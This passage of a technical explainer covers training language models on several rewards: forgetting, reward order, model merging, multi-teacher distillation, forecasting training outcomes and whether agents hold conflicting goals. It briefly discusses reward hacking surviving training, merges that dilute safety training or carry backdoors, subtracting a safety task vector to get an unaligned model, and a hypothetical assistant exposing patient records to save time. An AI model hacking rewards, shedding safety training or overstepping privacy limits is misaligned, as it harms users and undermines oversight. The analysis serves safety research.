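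How much the network forgot about clothing closely followed its KL divergence from the starting network on the *digit* task, regardless of the training method. The divergence accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in forgetting when calculated as in the KL penalty. A version that averages over the starting network's answers accounted for 96 per cent, and for 71 per cent in the language models. Training the network to imitate labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Staying close to the starting point is therefore what protects old abilities, and a model that learns from its own outputs tends to stay close.

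This makes forgetting easier to predict, because a developer can measure the divergence during training without testing every old ability. It may also help explain the Anthropic result. Shenfeld and colleagues measured abilities that a developer would want to keep, but if bad habits behave the same way, training that largely preserves old skills will also largely preserve old reward hacking. An explicit KL penalty does not reliably prevent a model from learning to hack in the first place. Golechha and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and their models learned to hack at most settings. The smaller Olmo model's overall misalignment score was 4.0 per cent with no penalty and 4.3 per cent with the largest.

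### The same rewards in a different order

In ideal training, if each stage penalizes moving away from the previous stage's model, the order of the rewards makes no difference. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers in mathematics, science and logic. They tried all six orders and also trained on all three domains at once.

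| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
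| All at once | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| A separate model for each | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |

The two models that learned logic first scored 87.3 and 81.7 on logic, and the two that learned it last scored 75.9 and 63.8. If forgetting were the only effect, the models that learned logic last would have scored higher, so the earlier rewards must have made logic harder to learn.

Results from pairs of subjects also don't predict the results for three. Training on science before logic lowered the logic score by 7.6 points compared with logic alone, and training on mathematics before logic lowered it by 0.3. Adding these effects gives a predicted logic score of about 80 for both three-subject orders that end in logic, but one of them scored 63.8. Training on mathematics before science beat the reverse order throughout. Yang and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible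 reasons, including the model's pretraining data. The exact figures for logic deserve some caution, because a model trained on logic alone scored 97.7 per cent in the training logs but 88.1 in the final comparison.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models on a reward for correct mathematics and a reward model's score for chat, one after the other, and found both forgetting of the first skill and difficulty in learning the second. Training on mathematics after chat sharply reduced the quality of the model's chat, though its final mathematics score was only 1.3 points below that of a mathematics specialist. Training on chat after mathematics did less damage to the first skill, but the model ended up 9.6 points worse at chat than one trained only on chat.

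They attribute the difference to the policy's entropy, which mathematics training lowered and chat training raised. A model that has narrowed to a few ways of replying produces little variety for the chat reward to select from. How much the first reward has changed a model therefore affects how much it can learn from a second, and Cai and colleagues recommend starting with training that keeps the model's replies varied. Wang and colleagues also put human preferences before mathematics, and when they reversed the preference and instruction stages, they got "much worse results". Yet *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that learned science and mathematics first and human preferences afterwards, so no order has become standard.

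Differences in testing may partly explain why Cai and colleagues saw serious forgetting while Shenfeld and colleagues saw little. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly measured knowledge, common sense and programming, which a model can retain while its chat style deteriorates. The chat scores of Cai and colleagues depend on open-ended writing, which a reward for correct mathematics does nothing to maintain.

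Training on all the rewards together removes the need to choose an order, but it does not always prevent interference. It gave the best average in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the jointly trained models did worse than the specialists, even in mathematics when 90 per cent of the prompts were mathematical. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports clear shortfalls in mathematics, chat and instruction following for a model trained on four domains at once, and a smaller shortfall in code. By contrast, *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference between domains in models that had first learned the basic formats by imitation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a successor to Wang and colleagues' model. The successor learned multiple-choice science, tool use and structured output in one stage, because its developers saw no loss from mixing them.

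Cai and colleagues traced part of the interference to updates that cancel each other, and they correct these updates separately in each module of the network. In the earlier two-parameter network, helpfulness improves fastest in the direction (3, 1) and harmlessness in the direction (−1, 1). Adding the two gives a step of (2, 2), which improves helpfulness by 8 units and leaves harmlessness unchanged. The correction first removes from each direction the part that works against the other, leaving (2, 2) for helpfulness and (−0.4, 1.2) for harmlessness. Their sum, (1.6, 3.2), still improves helpfulness by 8 units and also improves harmlessness by 1.6. Compared with ordinary mixed training, the method raised average scores across mathematics, chat and instruction following by 4.3 points on a Llama model and 4.5 on a Qwen model.

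Sometimes a reward has to be added later because the model can't yet do what it rewards. *PilotRL* (2025) trains agents to follow an overall plan and introduces its three rewards in stages. Applying all three from the start lowered performance by 3.32 per cent. Early in training, the model was still bad at following plans, and the rewards for planning and for carrying out the plan pushed it in conflicting directions.

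## Merged and ensembled language models, and how far their behaviour can be predicted

A developer who doesn't want to choose an order for the rewards can train a separate model on each one and combine the finished models. Averaging their parameters gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. An *ensemble* keeps the models separate, runs all of them and combines their probabilities for each token. This takes more compute, but the result is easier to predict mathematically. Several developers of large models now train a new student model on the separate models' outputs instead.

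### Adding up what training changed

Merging methods work with the *task vector*, the change that training made to a model's parameters:

$$\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the list of parameters before training and $\theta_i$ is the list after training on task $i$. The merged model is the starting model plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_i w_i\tau_i$$

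Suppose one training run raises a parameter from 0.50 to 0.56 and another lowers it from 0.50 to 0.48. The entries in the two task vectors are 0.06 and −0.02. With a weight of one half on each vector, the merged parameter is 0.52, the average of the two trained values.

Averaging the parameters of two good networks can easily produce a bad one. Suppose a toy network outputs the product of its two parameters. It gives 6 with parameters 2 and 3, and also with −2 and −3, but averaging the two sets gives parameters 0 and 0, and so an output of 0. Models that start from the same parameters and stay close to them are less likely to be incompatible in this way. Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if performance stays high all along the straight line between their parameters. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, list linear mode connectivity among the theoretical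 explanations for why merging works. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, found it in value models too.

If the changes are small, one can say more. A small enough change in the parameters changes the logarithm of a reply's probability in proportion, so adding task vectors adds their effects:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{merged}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\approx\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

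The right-hand side is a weighted sum of log-ratios, as in the product of policies. For small updates, merging therefore approximates the policy that ideal training on the weighted sum of rewards would produce. The approximation fails for large updates. If both parameters of the toy network start at 1, raising either by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the output, and raising both adds 0.0201, almost exactly the sum. Doubling either one adds 1, but doubling both adds 3 rather than 2, because the two changes interact in a way that cannot be seen in either trained network alone.

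### Soups for different rewards

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed merging models to serve people with different priorities. The developer trains one model per reward, starting each from the same model. If a user cares 70 per cent about helpfulness and 30 per cent about harmlessness, the merged model takes 0.7 of each parameter from the helpful model and 0.3 from the harmless one. The developer can change the mixture for another user without further training. Ramé and colleagues concluded that this efficiently yields Pareto-optimal models, which cannot do better on one reward without doing worse on another. They also found that merging can reduce the damage from a badly specified reward.

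Xie and colleagues dispute that merging models trained on one reward each is optimal. The earlier examples suggest a possible reason: such models learn the two extremes, and if neither has learned anything about the (9, 9) reply, their task vectors may contain nothing about it for a merge to recover. Xie and colleagues instead merge "backbone" models whose training takes several objectives into account. They also object that the path from parameters to output is long and complex, so choosing merging weights is an indirect way to control what a model writes. They therefore add a second step, in which merged value models adjust the output probabilities, and report that their system outperforms existing methods.

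Hamidieh and colleagues note that averaging trained adapters (small sets of added parameters) works less well as the number of models grows.

Developers can also merge reward models. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and makes alignment more robust. The merged model produces only one score, so developers can't apply a cautious rule such as taking the lowest of five scores, as they could with an ensemble.

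### Do agents trained by reinforcement learning merge well?

Most merging methods date from when specialist models learned by imitating example answers. Two 2026 studies tested these methods on models trained by reinforcement learning and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged three agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One wrote code, one used software tools and one used a memory to answer questions about long documents. Training had changed 3.2 per cent of the coding agent's parameters, 46.2 per cent of the tool agent's and 54.3 per cent of the memory agent's. The share of these changes that were unique to one agent was 6.3 per cent for the coding agent, 40.8 per cent for the tool agent and 47.5 per cent for the memory agent.

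Averaging shrinks these unique changes. If only the memory agent raised a parameter by 0.06, the average over three agents raises it by 0.02. Yuan and colleagues call this *signal dilution*. To test whether it matters, they added only an agent's unique changes to the starting model. The model improved on that agent's own tasks and did almost no worse on the others. When they cut the unique changes to a third of their size, performance on the agent's own tasks dropped sharply.

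Their remedy, RAM, averages a parameter only over the agents that changed it, so the change of 0.06 is kept in full. A variant, RAM+, slightly enlarges the changes unique to one agent to make up for what that agent loses where changes overlap. Its formula enlarges them by about 11 per cent for the memory agent and by the maximum, 20 per cent, for the coding agent.

Ren and colleagues instead compared ways of training the specialists. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, and then merged them in pairs. The models trained by reinforcement learning lost much less performance.

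Both studies used several standard methods. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors with a chosen multiplier. As *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, TIES first discards the smallest changes. For each parameter, it then finds whether the positive or negative changes are larger in total, and averages only the changes with that sign. For changes of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, the plain average is 0.13, while TIES gives 0.4. DARE drops some changes at random and enlarges the rest.

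To make the results comparable, the table gives the percentage by which merging lowered the average score, relative to using the right specialist for every test. For the three agents, the specialists' average on their own tests comes to 64.4.

| Merging method | Three RL agents (Yuan and colleagues) | Pairs of RL models (Ren and colleagues) | Pairs of imitation-trained models (Ren and colleagues) |
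|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | not tested | 17% | 26% |
| Task arithmetic | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| TIES | 7% | 7% | 23% |
| DARE with TIES | 3% | 7% | 23% |

The last column differs from the losses of 18 to 22 per cent that Ren and colleagues report. They calculate those losses from an average score of 61.5 for the unmerged imitation-trained models, but the five scores they list average 65.1.

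On this scale the two studies largely agree. Merging agents trained by reinforcement learning loses some performance, which Yuan and colleagues set out to recover. Ren and colleagues found that merging models trained by imitation loses more. The poor result for plain averaging also fits the dilution account, since averaging two models halves every change that training made to only one of them.

Dilution doesn't explain the coding results, though. Task arithmetic lowered the three agents' average on tool tests from 73.6 to 61.6 and on memory tests from 78.9 to 71.1, but raised their average on coding tests from 40.7 to 42.1. The other agents had also picked up some coding ability, and the memory agent beat the coding agent on two of the four coding tests. A developer who knew only which skill each agent was trained for would not have expected the coding average to rise.

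RAM+ averaged 66.6, about 3 per cent above the specialists. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to synergy between the agents, but the evidence for that is modest. The enlargement setting they used is the one that scored best on these same tests, and the other settings they tried averaged 65.4 to 65.8. On one of the tool tests, RAM+ scored 70.83 per cent and the tool agent 58.33, but these scores fit a test of 24 questions, in which case the gap would be three questions.

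### Why reinforcement learning leaves less to collide

Ren and colleagues found that imitation moved a model's parameters between 7 and 11 times as far as reinforcement learning did. When the model imitated its own successful answers, the parameters moved about a third as far as in ordinary imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues, who studied forgetting, likewise found that learning from its own outputs kept a model close to its starting point. Adding task vectors should also come closest to adding their effects when the updates are small.

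Updates in reinforcement learning also shrink as the model succeeds. Suppose the reward is pass or fail, the model passes with probability $p$, and the advantage is the reward minus its average. The average size of the advantage is then $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when the model passes half the time, 0.18 at 90 per cent and about 0.02 at 99 per cent. Imitation updates stay a similar size even when the model already gives the example answer. But on prompts where the model still passes half the time, the reinforcement learning updates haven't shrunk.

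Learning from failures seems to help too. When Ren and colleagues removed the updates from failed answers, the models learned less and lost more when they were merged.

Moving an imitation-trained model towards the merged model did real harm to its performance, whereas moving it the same distance in a random direction had little effect, so distance alone doesn't explain the damage. Random noise is a lenient comparison, because most random directions in a network with billions of parameters have little effect on performance. Still, the result suggests that the second task's changes interfere with the first task specifically.

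Performance on one task also fell much further than the average loss suggests. With TIES, the models trained by reinforcement learning lost 2 per cent or less in mathematics, code and instruction following, but the score on logic puzzles fell from 85.2 to 64.6. With plain averaging, it fell to 37.8. A developer could not have predicted the drop on logic puzzles from how well the models merged on most other tasks.

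### When one model lacks safety training

Averaging dilutes safety training as much as it dilutes tool use. Suppose a developer averages three models, only one of which has learned to refuse dangerous requests. The starting model refused half of them, and this model refuses 99 per cent. Averaging shrinks its task vector to a third of its original size. If effects add up as they do for small updates, the merged model refuses about 82 per cent of dangerous requests, so it answers 18 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent. This can happen even if the other two models contain nothing harmful.

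The concern is established. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured the loss in a simple case, where instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B were merged with their base models. As the base model's share increased, scores for avoiding toxic text fell until they levelled off near those of the base models, around 43 to 60 per cent. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 per cent for Qwen.

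*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The measurements fit this claim for two models and two tests, but don't establish it in general. A merged network can behave unlike either of its parts, as the toy network did. It may also combine the base model's lack of restraint with some of the instruction-trained model's ability to carry out requests, and neither test measures that combination.

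Merging a model with a dedicated safety expert can also fail. On harmful prompts, *AlignMerge* (2025) found "a small but important set of failure modes" in ordinary merges. These merges often leaked technical hints and got worse at ordinary tasks. *AlignMerge* proposes constraining the merge so that it stays close to the safety expert's behaviour on harmful prompts. In its examples, the merged model avoids the expert's fault of refusing to discuss any protest or security-training scenario.

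A merged model can inherit defects without anyone noticing. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that naive merging may pass on or amplify security weaknesses in one of the models, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger). Adding a safety task vector makes a model safer, but someone can also deliberately subtract it from a safety-trained model, which can recover an unaligned version. The survey also describes SafeMERGE, a method that aims to preserve safety by merging only selected layers.

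A developer can thus predict the direction of the change when some of the models lack safety training. Predicting which dangerous requests the merged model will answer is much harder, because the averaged weights don't directly show how it will reply to a particular request.

### Forecasting a training run without doing it

Under ideal conditions, the product of policies trained on individual rewards equals the policy that training on the combined reward would produce, so the product gives a forecast of that policy. In the most direct test so far, Hamidieh and colleagues trained policies on individual rewards, multiplied them, and then trained on the combined reward to check the forecast.

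Most of their models had 0.6 billion parameters and started from Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers trained one set of experts on 20 rewards that a program can compute from the text, such as formality, readability and vocabulary diversity. They trained other sets on published reward models, including a pair for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each combined reward, they measured how much of the trained policy's gain in reward the forecast achieved. They also measured the KL divergence between the two policies, because policies can earn the same reward while behaving differently.

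On mathematics problems, one expert learned to answer correctly and the other to answer briefly. The combined rewards gave correctness a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. At all three weights, the product's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the policy trained on the combined reward, and its average answer length was within 15 tokens. The best single expert differed from that policy by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. The starting model's typical answer had 433 tokens.

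Training is partly random, so even a perfect method could not match a particular run exactly. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the training with a different seed and used the gap between the two runs as a baseline. In mathematics, the product recovered nearly all of the gain in reward, in the same range as the repeated run. When brevity counted at least as much as correctness, the product was also closer to the first run in KL divergence than the repeated run was.

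One experiment tested tool use on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with one reward for correct calls and another for thinking in at most 168 words. As the weight on brevity rose, the product's thinking became shorter, as the trained policy's did. At the two largest weights, the product's thinking was even shorter than the trained policy's.

With the reward models, the product achieved between 78 and 108 per cent of the trained policies' gains. On all three mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness, it was closer to the trained policy than the starting model was, but its KL divergence from the trained policy was still typically 58 per cent of the starting model's. The figure was 29 per cent for mixtures of four general reward models, which largely agree, so the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness was harder to reproduce.

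### How strong the forecast should be

For the rewards computed by a program, the plain product of the experts moved too little from the starting model. Training had discarded the scale of the rewards, so a policy trained on an average of many rewards moved about as far as one trained on a single reward. But averaging the experts' log-ratios cancels much of their effect when they are unrelated. If four unrelated log-ratios of equal size are each weighted by one quarter, their average is half as large as each one alone, so the researchers double it. The exact correction depends on how much the experts overlap, and the researchers can compute it without training on the combined reward.

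After this correction, the product recovered between 83 and 100 per cent of the gain. On nine combined rewards, its median error equalled that of a second training run, although the second run came closer on six. For experts trained with GRPO, a simpler forecast that used only the expert with the largest weight had a similar error on reward.

Experts trained *offline*, by direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of replies, gave a weaker result. Their product reached roughly the right reward, but it was closer than the starting model to the trained policy's behaviour in only 13 of 32 cases. With GRPO, which trains on the model's own outputs, it was closer in all 32, a difference that a developer would have missed by checking only the reward.

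Multiplying probabilities token by token caused a large error in the recipe example but made little difference here. Hamidieh and colleagues reweighted samples to imitate the whole-reply product for three combined rewards. The average reward barely changed, and the reweighted policy was further from the trained one in all six comparisons. Their replies had at most 96 tokens, so the check provides little evidence about longer ones.

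### Rewards outside the set

Developers often want to know what an entirely new reward would do. No exact formula applies, so the researchers use regression to fit weights for the existing experts. They sample several replies to each of a few hundred prompts, score them with the new reward, and find the weighted sum of log-ratios that best predicts the scores. About 100 prompts with four replies each gave nearly the same weights as the full sample.

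How well the regression predicts scores on prompts left out of the fit is the *coverage* of the new reward:

$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{\sum(\text{actual}-\text{predicted})^2}{\sum(\text{actual})^2}$$

Each score is measured relative to the average for its prompt. If two replies score 1 and −1 and the regression predicts 0.5 and −0.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared scores to 2, so coverage is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The developer can compute coverage before generating any replies with the combined policy.

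Hamidieh and colleagues then left out one expert at a time and tried to predict it from the rest. They counted a prediction as a failure if it neither recovered half of the reward gain nor came closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Of the 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed, all with offline-trained experts, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage.

This standard is lenient because success on either measure was enough. With GRPO, predictions with high coverage typically recovered 55 per cent of the gain, compared with 22 per cent for those with low coverage. Strengthening the combination didn't make up for low coverage, because the experts lacked the direction in which the new reward would have moved the model.

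The cut-off between high and low coverage also doesn't carry over from one set of experts to another. For the programmed rewards it was 0.3. None of the ten diverse reward models reached that level, so the researchers divided them at the median. In a set of four reward models, coverage was near zero, yet the predictions recovered between 56 and 83 per cent of the gain because the four largely agreed. Coverage is more useful for ranking predictions within one set than for deciding whether to trust a single prediction.

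The method worked especially well when the reward models came from the same family. Five experts trained on smaller reward models predicted the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model of that family. Their product recovered the whole gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. Nine experts trained on reward models from other groups recovered 60 per cent of the gain, less than the 70 per cent from using the large reward model to select the best of 16 replies. The same-family test was an easy case because the smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data as the large one.

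### Many rewards, fewer kinds of change

The predictions for new rewards work partly because different rewards change behaviour in similar ways. The 20 experts trained with GRPO had almost unrelated parameter changes, yet their log-ratios varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Among the ten diverse reward models, the log-ratios of nine experts explained a median of 88 per cent of the variation in the tenth expert's log-ratio, while nine rewards explained only 50 per cent of the variation in the tenth reward.

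Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the starting model may have only a few directions that are easy to amplify, or that different rewards may share useful behaviours. The size of the effect depends on which replies one examines, and for the set of four reward models it appeared only on the starting model's replies. But it does show that parameters are a poor guide to behaviour, since two agents can change unrelated parameters, as the tool and memory agents often did, and still change what they write in similar ways.

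### What the samples miss

A theorem in the same study bounds the forecast's error. If the regression's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible reply, the KL divergence between the whole-reply product and the ideal trained policy is at most $\varepsilon^2/2\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Coverage, however, measures the average error on sampled replies.

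The difference matters for reward hacking. Suppose the combined policy produces some exploit once in 10,000 replies, and the new reward scores it 15 points higher than the regression predicts. With a penalty coefficient of 1, ideal training multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million, so the trained policy would use it in more than 99 per cent of replies. A sample of 400 replies from the combined policy has a 96 per cent chance of missing the exploit, in which case coverage stays the same. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test whether their method predicts rare, unintended effects, such as the hallucinated oracle in NetHack.

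The experiments also used small models and short training runs, kept the prompts the same while changing the reward, and included a penalty or equivalent term that kept language models close to a common starting point. Nobody yet knows how accurate the forecasts would be with large models, long training or no penalty. Even so, Hamidieh and colleagues showed that a developer can often predict the trade-off between two measured qualities before doing the training run.

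### One student, several teachers

Running every expert for each token takes a lot of compute, so an ensemble suits forecasting better than deployment. Multi-teacher distillation transfers the specialists' behaviour to one model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* presents it as a solution to the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill weakens another. Xiaomi's developers first train a general model by imitation, then train separate teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.

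For each token that the student writes, the training signal is

$$A_t=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}+\alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

where the probabilities are those of the next token given the text so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the first term is 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the term is −1.39. The second term rewards the final result, such as a correct answer, with a weight of $\alpha$.

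Without the second term, the ideal student copies the relevant teacher exactly on every prompt. Adding the term gives the objective the same form as KL-penalised training with the teacher as the reference model, so the ideal student follows the teacher but favours replies with better outcomes. The student can therefore surpass its teacher, but a flaw in the outcome reward can also lead it away from a well-behaved teacher.

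The results for MiMo-V2-Flash show how closely a real student matches this forecast. Where no specialist did better than the student, an earlier version of the student served as the teacher.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
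| Hard conversation prompts (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains, but the student fell short on 4 of the 12 tests listed. In web research, it gained only about a third of the available improvement. The teacher for that domain was trained by imitation, while the mathematics, programming and software-repair teachers were trained by reinforcement learning. In creative writing, the student got worse than before, although its teacher was its own earlier version. Training in other domains most likely changed parameters that creative writing also uses, though one training run can't rule out chance. None of the listed tests measures safety, although one teacher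 specialised in it, so the results don't show whether the safety training survived.

Other developers use variations of the same plan. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each trained first by imitation and then by GRPO. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' probabilities over the entire vocabulary, to measure their divergence more faithfully.

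*Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four teachers and keeps only each teacher's 32 most likely tokens, pooling the rest into one category. The student therefore learns how much total probability to give the unlikely tokens, but not how to divide it among them. This saves work and hardly affects typical replies, but rare behaviour depends on those unlikely tokens.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the teachers for the later model MiMo-V2.5 include a frozen copy of the student. The copy anchors the student to its starting behaviour on prompts where other teachers would push it towards unfamiliar outputs. This resembles a KL penalty towards the starting model, but applies only to selected prompts.

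None of these designs settles every conflict between teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* lists the decisions that remain: which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets, and what to do when the domains call for different behaviour. In *Micius-Flash*, each reply or sequence of actions gets feedback only from its assigned teacher. If a system with this rule also had a safety teacher, a request for malware inside a coding task could go to the coding teacher alone. The safety teacher might refuse the same request in conversation, but its probabilities would not affect training on the coding task. The student could then learn to refuse such requests in chats but comply in coding tasks, and no training step would show the two teachers disagreeing.

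## Whether a combined agent holds conflicting goals

A student model trained with separate safety and coding teachers might refuse to write malware in chats but write it as one step in a coding project. It may have two goals, avoiding harm and finishing the project, and the situation determines which one it acts on. Or it may have one goal that gives harm less weight in coding projects. Both descriptions fit everything the developer has observed, but the developer needs to know which is closer to the truth to predict what the student will do when a user in a chat pastes in half a malicious program and asks for the rest.

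### One exchange rate

The simplest account is that training on several rewards leaves an agent with one settled preference. For example, the thermostat learned a single threshold from two rewards. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the natural form of such a preference is a weighted sum of the rewards.

Suppose developers train an assistant to repair software quickly and to protect private data. While repairing a hospital's database, it finds a shortcut that would save three hours but briefly expose some patients' records. If it values each hour saved at 1 and each exposed record at −0.5, it takes the shortcut when four records would be exposed (3 − 2 = 1) and rejects it when eight would be (3 − 4 = −1). The switching point is six records, whether the question comes up in a chat or in a coding tool. A developer who measured how the assistant weighs hours against records in a few situations could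 predict its choice in others.

### Tendencies tied to situations

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a different picture, *shard theory*, to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as shards, which form through reinforcement and influence decisions when particular situations activate them. When a friend smiles, for example, a person's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a pull towards friendship that is strongest in similar situations.

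The theory also covers artificial networks. According to LessWrong's page on *shard theory*, reinforcement strengthens the circuits behind a successful shard, so the shard is more likely to activate on similar inputs. The page also says that shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough for a researcher to model them as negotiating with each other.

In the hospital case, the assistant's choice would then depend on which training examples the situation resembles. It may protect the eight records when they show patients' names and diagnoses, like the examples in its privacy training, but expose the same records when it finds them in a table called "tmp_04" late in a long coding session. No single exchange rate predicts both choices. To forecast them, the developer would need to know which cues were present when each tendency was rewarded.

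### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) models an agent as a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee keeps whichever of the two pizzas it already has, because the member who wants that topping vetoes the swap.

An agent with a single utility function might also refuse both swaps if it valued the pizzas equally, but adding olives to the pepperoni pizza can distinguish that agent from the committee. Suppose both members like olives, so the committee prefers pepperoni with olives to plain pepperoni. It still won't swap either of them for a mushroom pizza, or a mushroom pizza for either of them. If these refusals meant equal value, the mushroom pizza would have the same utility as each pepperoni pizza. The two pepperoni pizzas would then have equal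 utility, but the committee prefers the one with olives. No utility function fits these choices, so the committee has no complete ranking.

These preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can make money by charging the committee for a series of swaps that returns it to its original option. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, provided the number of options is finite, though some preferences need more members than others. But the representation describes only what the agent chooses, so an agent could behave like a committee without containing parts that correspond to the members.

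A committee's final outcome depends on where it starts. If the hospital's records are locked, the privacy member vetoes exposing them, but if an earlier engineer has already exposed them to speed up the repair, the repair member may veto locking them again. The committee members can block each other even when they judge every option correctly, unlike the agent that waits forever between two prizes because it overrates waiting.

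### Deals between the members

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew part of his claim because he had come to believe that the members could do better by giving up some of their vetoes in advance. Suppose John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They will receive a few random offers to swap their pizza. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

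Suppose John and David would end up with mushroom 30 per cent of the time, anchovy 30 per cent and pepperoni 40 per cent. Before any offers arrive, John agrees to allow some of the mushroom-to-anchovy swaps, and David agrees to allow some of the anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps. If each concession shifts 10 percentage points, mushroom falls to 20 per cent, anchovy stays at 30 and pepperoni rises to 50. Both gain on average. As long as the committee has gaps of the kind the olives revealed, another such deal is available. Once the gaps are gone, the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser.

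*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as an intuitive argument and lists several weak points. The argument assumes that the members ignore the future when they consider a swap but plan ahead when they sign the contract. The members may also disagree about which offers are likely, in which case no contract may suit both. A neural network contains no literal contract, but training could have the same effect if it favoured networks whose tendencies gave way to each other at the right moments. More training on situations where the aims conflict should then bring an agent closer to one exchange rate, at least in those situations. This matters for safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown, which would be hard to sustain if agents tended to close those gaps.

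In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo (2024) expects bargaining to continue and not necessarily to settle into one fixed sum. He treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. These subagents bargain with a higher-level goal, which is to make the whole set of goals more systematic. Outside incentives, such as training, affect each goal's bargaining position but don't determine the outcome. A goal that secured influence early could keep it after other parts of the agent become far more capable, much as an adult may still honour a childhood ambition. The hospital assistant might then expose the records because its concern for privacy had won a concession elsewhere in an earlier bargain. A developer who didn't know about that bargain would have no way to predict the exposure.

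Ngo calls these ideas speculative and vague. He concedes that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, could change a network's goals without their consent. It is also unclear what would make an agreement between goals binding. He tentatively suggests that a later version of the agent has a reason to keep earlier promises, because breaking them would give its successors a reason to break its own.

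### Different rewards for different parts

A designer can also train parts of one agent on different rewards, and some tasks seem to require it. One part of a songbird's brain controls its singing, and another decides whether to practise or look for food. The part that controls singing should get more reward the better the song sounds. But a bird that sings badly has the most to gain from practice, so the other part should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. One shared reward can't do both, so the two areas evolved to receive different signals.

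Perception is another case. If an unpleasant surprise adjusted every part of a camper's brain to make that surprise less likely, seeing a huge spider in his tent might teach him to keep his eyes closed or to mistake spiders for something harmless. His judgement of what is in the tent should be adjusted only for accuracy, regardless of what he wants to be true.

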